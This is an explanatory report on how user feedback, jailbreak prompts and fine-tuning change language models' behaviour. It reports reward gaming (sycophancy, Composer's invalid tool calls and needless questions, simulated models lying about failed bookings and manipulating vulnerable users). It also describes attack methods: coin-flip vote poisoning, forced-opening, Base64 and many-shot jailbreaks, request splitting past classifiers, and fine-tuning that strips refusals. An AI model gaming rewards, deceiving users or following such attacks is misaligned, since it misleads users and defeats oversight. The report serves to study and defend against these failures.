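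Learning from users can make models better. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 14,000 logged conversations without votes or ratings. They computed how probable each word of an answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message, then trained the model toward those probabilities. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved on all five benchmark scores, though mostly by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on one of them but lost 1.2 points on hard math and coding prompts.

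Liu and colleagues tested a different method, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users were praising the model for not refusing an improper request. A company that reinforces whatever users praise will therefore reinforce some successful jailbreaks.

### When flattery wins

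Most companies combine several reward signals, so the effect of users' approval depends on how much weight it gets. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An accurate answer points out the flaws, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. A primary score for correctness and helpfulness gives the accurate answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' approval averages 0.5 for the accurate answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval has weight *w*, the total reward is

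(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score.

| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The two totals are equal when 0.9 − 0.4*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that weight, training makes the flattering answer more likely. In general, this threshold is the accurate answer's lead on the primary score divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on approval.

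The tipping point varies by question. If the user had shown the chatbot a poem, the honest answer might have only a 0.1 advantage on the primary score, and the tipping point would fall to 0.2. If a company gave approval a weight of 0.3, its chatbot would then flatter users about their poems but still answer accurately about business plans. A test made up of questions with checkable answers could miss the change.

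The flattering answer can also win without any increase in approval's weight. With weights of 0.6 on the primary score and 0.4 on approval, the accurate answer is narrowly ahead. If a third signal, perhaps for up-to-date information, takes 0.2 of the primary score's weight and rates both answers the same, the flattering answer moves ahead. Excluding the new signal's equal contribution, it scores 0.60 and the accurate answer scores 0.56.

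### The GPT-4o update

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI later reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

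Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behavior. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users liked the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that it was known internally as HH and that people were also more likely to come back to it daily.

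The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in its release process, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good metrics. OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25.

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but did not change the weights. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

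The evidence that user feedback caused the flattery is good but incomplete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who were part of a team that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's own investigation found it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. However, OpenAI's longer account presents its explanation as an early assessment and gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from that data and how much from the other changes.

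The rollback was also incomplete, because restoring an earlier version keeps any faults that version had. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

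### Cursor's five-hour loop

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor's training loop is much faster and can produce a new checkpoint of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that this training had improved Composer 1.5 in A/B tests. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but they could add up if the company can repeat them several times a day.

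The loop also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. One involved tool calls, which the model must write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally removed any example with an invalid call from the training data, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as bad responses.

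The model's other way of avoiding penalties was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a risky edit has a 30% chance of earning +1 and a 70% chance of earning −1. Its average reward is −0.4, which is worse than the 0 earned by asking a clarifying question. Composer began to ask such questions instead of making risky edits. Sometimes that's what a programmer wants, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and without a fix the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

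Neither company was under attack. Most users who gave flattery a thumbs-up presumably meant their rating, and Cursor's users only wanted their code written.

### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because any step from data collection to the reward calculation may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempt to game the reward therefore alerts developers to a flaw in the training system.

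The GPT-4o case partly supports them, since the public exposed in a weekend what OpenAI's evaluations had missed. But users in the A/B test had liked the same model, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train it. The useful warning came from complaints that were not part of the reward. Users can expose a fault this way only if the company watches something other than the score it is training on. Cursor, for example, caught Composer's needless questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code.

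Cursor's argument also depends on its reward measuring what users want, and both dodges arose because it didn't. Simulated training has similar problems, and staff can catch them there too. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 sometimes left long reasoning in code comments or used only the terminal, and the team added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor also saw unexpected reward gaming when it trained Composer 2.5 on many synthetic tasks. These examples don't show whether simulation or live use exposes cheating faster, but a fault caught in simulation is caught before it reaches customers.

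Programmers are also unusually good at noticing failure, because bad code tends to break. Other users may not be able to tell when a model has failed. Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users. In one setup, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so training led it to claim that the booking had succeeded.

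In another setup, the assistant acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Training produced a model that encouraged those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Average satisfaction would look fine. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a better than one in three chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original either.

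Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the vulnerable ones' backgrounds to suggest gullibility, although they report that the effect didn't depend on those hints. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The result is still a serious problem for Cursor's argument, because the harmed users may be the ones who click thumbs-up.

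### One user and a few hundred votes

An attacker needs only an ordinary account to use the same loop. But users can vote only on what the model writes, so anyone who wants to promote a false claim must first get the model to make it.

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to flip a coin and give one answer for heads and another for tails. In one example, heads was a statement that a "wag" is an African jungle animal that likes apples, and tails was that no such species is recognized. The attacker upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. The coin flip matters because if the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, training could do little to make that answer more likely.

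In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback. Before and after training, they asked the model to choose between the true and false statements, without the coin-flip instructions. It chose the false statement about wags 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker had also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. For fake financial news, such as a sharp fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

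About 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and adding honest feedback weakened the attack surprisingly little. With 10,000 clean examples mixed in, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. If they're right, having many honest users isn't enough to protect a popular service.

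These figures overstate what an ordinary user would see, because each test offered only two answers. A model that picks the false one 51% of the time no longer favors the true one, but it may not give the false answer when it isn't offered as a choice. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model went back to its old answers in all the smaller experiments. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. *LLM Hypnosis* also reports that the attack works with DPO, a different training method, but the figures are much lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

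Insecure code was more worrying. With 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work by Nika and colleagues, which found that misleading a model trained on a fixed set of preferences may take a large amount of poisoned data. The weak results for open-ended facts are consistent with this. A few hundred votes probably can't change what a large commercial model says about a well-known subject, but they might tip a choice between two answers the model was already likely to give. Nobody outside the companies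 can check this properly. Hillel and colleagues worked with small models and couldn't test commercial safeguards.

### Models that learn during a conversation

Some newer systems keep learning between versions. In test-time learning, the service updates a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, during the conversation, so each message the user sends is both a request and training data.

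In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could exploit this learning to get harmful answers. They wrote 100 sequences of 12 messages, each starting with a harmless request and escalating in small steps to a harmful one. The service updated the adapter after each of the first 11 messages. To separate the effect of learning from ordinary persuasion, they also sent the same messages to the same models with updates switched off.

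Learning raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points across four small open models. When the attacker could try the last request ten times, the increase was 22.25 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, success within ten tries rose from 20% to 51%. Most of the increase disappeared when the models answered the same messages but updated on harmless text, which is good evidence that the attack worked partly by changing the models' weights.

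This attack has much more limited effects than poisoned votes. The service discards the adapter when the session ends, so no other user gets the altered model, and starting a new conversation undoes the damage. That would change if a company kept the adapters or merged them into the shared model.

It is also fairly easy to detect. Feng and colleagues ran a safety classifier on each message, and it flagged all 100 sequences before the final request. An attacker could try subtler messages, but two other types of attack that avoided openly harmful requests did not consistently benefit from the updates. By contrast, a detector that looked for suspicious changes in the model itself missed all 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. The service should therefore check messages before the model learns from them, since checking the weights afterwards may be too late.

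### What the safeguards can catch

Capping each user's influence makes it harder for a single attacker to corrupt the model. If 100 votes can shift an answer and each account gets five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. But the cap has to cover a long enough period. If the cap is only five votes per update and the model updates every five hours, one account could cast 100 votes in a little over four days. A cap also wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, which didn't depend on any one user having too much influence.

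A company can also check claims before the model learns them. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested this in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, using small models that learned from a stream of true and false statements. Some recent methods select whatever is most surprising to the model, reasonably assuming that surprising information is new, but lies about familiar facts are surprising too. Models trained this way learned 84–93% of the lies in the stream, and 99–100% of those that contradicted facts they had already learned.

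Adding another AI model as a judge blocked most of the lies, but it also blocked many true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 1% of the lies but rejected about half of the true claims, almost all of them unsourced. Another judge, phi4, accepted only 30% of legitimate updates to familiar facts even when given a trusted source. Letting sourced claims bypass the judge helped until the researchers planted matching documents for 30% of the lies about familiar facts. The system then learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 with the judge alone.

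Such checks work better on factual claims than on flattery, which may contain nothing false. Williams and colleagues used a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In the booking setup, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

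Regression tests, which compare a new checkpoint with the old one, can catch broad damage but are much weaker against narrow changes. Metales and Grabenheinrich used one as their main safety check and were disappointed. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 15.3% of what the model learned without the test and 14.7% with it. The share of new facts the model learned fell from 67% without the test to 40% with it. The test covered only other facts, and a lie about one fact hardly affects answers about others. A better test would include the subjects that users have recently been voting on. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o incident was sensible for the same reason.

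Delaying release gives people time to notice problems the tests miss. After the incident, OpenAI said it would consider an opt-in trial phase and would block a launch over behavior problems even when the A/B results looked good. The commitment to block launches matters more, because OpenAI's testers had already noticed the problem, and a longer trial would have helped only if someone was prepared to act on it. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could help if users tire of flattery but would help less with users who keep coming back for it.

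Delaying releases creates a technical problem for a loop like Cursor's. Jackson and colleagues want the training data to come from the model they are training, or one very close to it. If the company holds each checkpoint for a week but keeps training, users will be reacting to an old model while the updates go to a newer one, which makes training harder and increases the risk of reinforcing a behavior too much. Cursor could instead pause training while it tests each checkpoint, but the loop would then take longer than five hours.

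## What can a user's prompt change, and for how long?

A jailbreak normally lasts only for the conversation it happens in, but during that conversation a few paragraphs of text can undo behavior that the developer spent months training.

### Why text can override training

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it is more likely to refuse a forbidden request than to answer it, but doesn't give it a rule it has to obey. The probability of a refusal depends on the whole context, much of which the user writes.

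Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two causes, the first of which is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. One family of attacks asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. When the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another family forbids the apologies and stock words that refusals usually contain. When they reversed those rules, the prompt produced no forbidden answers, which is good evidence that the attack depends on what the instructions say and not just on their length or oddity.

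The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. A large model learns codes, ciphers and less common languages from the web, but most of the refusals it is trained on are in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and answered some that they refused in English.

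Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate. The figures describe models from early 2023, but the prediction that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem has held up well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a competition in which more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. The big improvements came from companies' deliberate spending on defenses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second cause to combined techniques, which may succeed even when the model resists each one alone, because its safety training never included the combination.

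A prompt can also change a model's behavior through examples. In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil et al. (2024) filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a real question at the end. With only a few dialogues, the model still refused. As the number rose toward 256, harmful answers became more common, following a power law, in which each doubling of the examples has the same proportional effect. Harmless tasks learned from examples in a prompt follow similar curves. The attack therefore seems to use the model's ordinary ability to learn patterns from its context, which a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful.

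According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), training a model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Screening and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

### Drift without an attacker

More recent research finds that behavior can also shift in long conversations when nobody is trying to change it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who measured significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds. They suggest that the system prompt gradually loses influence over the answers because it stays the same length while the conversation grows.

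In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the drift inside three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 roles and found one main direction of variation, with the default assistant near one end and characters such as ghosts and bards near the other. During conversations, coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the internal activity within its normal range reduced harmful replies without reducing the models' abilities, but an operator that rents a model usually can't access its internal activity.

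*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations and found drift in long coding sessions as well. The drift was substantial only in some models and mostly affected tone and how the model described itself, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. The models were also continuing a transcript that another system had produced, so they might drift less in sessions of their own. Coding tools often compact a long session by replacing its older parts with a summary. This didn't reliably reset the drift, but a single reminder of the intended role largely did. An assistant that keeps compacting its context can stay in the same session for days, so an effect that lasts "until the conversation ends" may last a long time.

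Commercial models still have this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, 99.3% of the model's replies to single risky messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless. In longer conversations on the same subject, the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time (±14 points). The extra replies in a longer conversation don't seem enough to explain the gap, because ten independent replies, each with a 99.3% chance of being harmless, would all be harmless 93% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different prompts and grading, but Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model relax limits it had already set in a conversation. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the figure for long conversations rose to 94%.

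### Bing, Chevrolet and DPD

In February 2023, Microsoft released a test version of a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self". It declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose's conversation didn't change the model for anyone else, but other testers got hostile or romantic replies in their own chats, sometimes without looking for them. That suggests a weakness in the launch version more than damage by any one user. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could pull the chatbot away from its intended tone, and it limited chats to five turns, a cap it later relaxed. The cap was crude but reasonable, because it limited how much conversation could build up.

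The Chevrolet case, in December 2023, was simpler. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on a California dealership's website to agree with everything the customer said and to call each reply a binding offer. He then offered a dollar for a large SUV, and the bot accepted. Bakke did not get the car, and his instructions did not carry over to the next customer's chat, but the screenshots spread and other people came to try tricks of their own. The dealership removed the bot. The bot had also been writing computer code for visitors, so it probably never had effective limits for Bakke to override.

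DPD, a delivery company, had a similar embarrassment in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, couldn't get its chatbot to help find a parcel, so he asked it to swear and to write a poem about a useless chatbot. It did both, and criticized DPD as well. There were no reports of the bot swearing at customers who hadn't asked it to. DPD blamed an error that followed a system update the day before, and switched off the AI part of the chat. If DPD was right, the update created the weakness and Beauchamp found it. Sending the same messages to the previous version would have tested this.

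### One percent, a hundred times

A safeguard that fails 1% of the time sounds strong, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%, but the chance rises to 63% again if an attacker sends 1,000 messages, which software can do quickly.

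Real attempts aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. Suppose the 1% is an average over many prompts, of which one in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% for someone who picks 100 different prompts. Attackers also improve their chances by learning from failures. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an attacking model gets 400 calls to the target, gets a signal when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Once an attack works, other people can copy it, and their first attempt may be almost certain to succeed until the company fixes the gap. A company can reduce an attacker's chances by suspending the account. If it does so after ten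 suspicious messages, it prevents the other 90.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this kind of learning matters by testing 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and injected instructions. Most had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the researchers ran a loop that wrote candidate prompts, scored the target's responses and revised the more promising prompts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense adds an optimized protective prompt to block jailbreaks, and an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and together they broke every scenario.

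Nasr and colleagues had a great deal of computing power and, for some attacks, access to the target's internals. They also attacked research defenses one at a time, with no company monitoring their accounts. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often a customer could jailbreak a commercial chatbot, but they do show that a near-zero score against a fixed list of old attacks is very weak evidence of safety.

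### What each layer stops

Refusal training is the first layer of defense, and it has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is a lot when an attacker can try repeatedly. In Anthropic's broader test of single harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% on claude.ai, which has one. Its failure rate was about 11 times as high without the system prompt, although Anthropic's strict grading counted some answers that discouraged the harm as failures. Operators that rent the bare model may therefore see more harmful responses than users of the developer's own chatbot.

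A second layer uses classifiers, which are separate programs that examine the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Such disguises make the model worse at its task. Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

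The researchers' solution was a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are too small to prove much. At the old rate, testers would expect to find about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five.

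The final system first runs a check on the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight target questions about weapons. However, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the final version's good result may partly reflect who tested it.

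AISI's testing suggests that safeguards are improving but can still be broken. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies puts the times at about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

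The strongest defenses cover only a few subjects. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Classifiers for weapons and hacking would not have stopped Sydney's declarations of love, the one-dollar car or DPD's poem. A dealership worried about false promises needs its own filter and, more importantly, a sales process in which a chatbot can't agree to a price.

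The third layer is account-level monitoring, which can catch a plan spread over several conversations. A classifier that checks one harmless-looking request at a time is unlikely to recognize such a plan. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a feature works. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, and in each one a less capable model supplied the crucial steps.

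OpenAI now gives its monitoring more context for high-risk users and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This should make slow attacks harder, but it does less against someone who opens several accounts or, like the Trajectory Labs testers, finishes the attack with a different model.

### The cost in wrongful refusals

Any filter also blocks some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. They also added 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share wrongly flagged is lower.

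These rates are low partly because few people ask a chatbot anything that resembles a question about nerve agents. Cybersecurity is much harder, since defenders and attackers often need the same information. Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, knowing that it would block some benign requests. When the classifier flags a request, the service usually sends it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, so the share affected could be almost one in twenty. The user still gets an answer, but a security worker who is paying for the stronger model may not get to use it. OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's safeguards may pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

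Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are and how serious the harm would be. In Anthropic's tests, claude.ai's system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses by 4.86 percentage points but raised its refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. If a service received 100,000 sensitive requests and 1% were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 340 wrongful refusals, or about seven for each harmful response prevented. That is worthwhile if the harmful responses would help someone build a working weapon, but not if they would only be rude.

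### Is a jailbreak misuse or corruption?

Talking a chatbot into swearing is arguably misuse rather than corruption, since the model is intact afterwards. This objection is right that the model doesn't need repair. If DPD had treated Beauchamp's poem as a sign of damaged weights, it could have replaced the model and left a badly written system prompt in place.

But much of what happens in long conversations isn't misuse. When a person in distress confides in a chatbot for hours, its replies can depart from what the operator intended and tested. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured doesn't require bad intent.

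Ending the session ends the change to the model's behavior but does not reverse its consequences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaks that only produce unsafe text from those that change what an application does. If an assistant is connected to other software, the same jailbreak can make it send a message or alter a file. An operator should therefore check what the assistant sent or changed, whether it saved a note to persistent memory, and whether the conversation is due to go into training data.

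## What can a customer's fine-tuning undo or add?

A customer who removes a model's refusals through fine-tuning only has to do it once, whereas a jailbreak has to be repeated in each new conversation. Customers can also remove refusals by accident.

### Paid services and downloaded weights

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own computers, and the customer can use that copy but never gets the weights. This lets the developer read the data, add its own examples, test the result and shut the copy down later.

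Other developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, let people download the weights. A customer can then train on any data, with any settings, on a rented machine. The developer doesn't hear about it and can't take the weights back. A license may forbid some uses, but the training will still work.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of access in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat from its downloaded weights, and sent each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful score, before and after fine-tuning.

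| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "obedient" persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another public instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the number of worst answers from about 6 to about 293 and cost less than $0.20. The persona examples, which contained nothing harmful, gave the model a new name and showed it agreeing enthusiastically to requests such as writing something funny about cats.

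The last two rows matter most to an airline that only wants a better customer-service assistant. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, yet a single pass of training on either one weakened refusals. More aggressive training settings weakened them further.

These models are old, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, so the figures don't describe today's services. But fine-tuning can still weaken a newer model's safeguards by accident. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

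Fine-tuning on a few harmful answers can weaken refusals on every subject. Training makes those answers more likely, and refusing less in general is probably a smaller change to the model than learning an exception for each one, because refusals seem to depend on a small part of what the model computes. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If training gets the model to open with agreement, it tends to go on to comply, as in jailbreaks that dictate the opening. The attack on Llama with ten harmful examples needed only five updates to the weights.

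Harmless data probably weakens safety training in a different way. Bach and colleagues measured each Dolly example's gradient, which is how strongly training on it would change the model's weights. The largest gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, where the model would have written something longer. Qwen answered 18.4% of the harmful requests after training on those examples, and 5.8% after training on the same number with mid-sized gradients. The researchers think large gradients partly reverse safety training and return the model toward its state after pretraining, though their measurements of the gradients' directions support this only weakly.

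### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give malicious answers on subjects that aren't in the dataset, an effect Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers expressed a wish to take over the world or a willingness to kill people.

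The usual figure for how often the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers is 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions the original team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is the better estimate, but it is still too high for a commercial assistant.

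Betley and colleagues trained two copies of the model as controls. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither copy became malicious, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned from the difference between slipping a flaw into a stranger's program, which is hostile, and giving a teacher an example of one, which is helpful.

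Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone asked the car-maintenance copy for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers didn't do this. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking the data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

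To find the mechanism, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the behavior changed. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the damaged copies behave better.

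Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This would also explain the result of the teaching control, since an ordinary helpful assistant would write flawed code for a class.

### Can a little good data reverse it?

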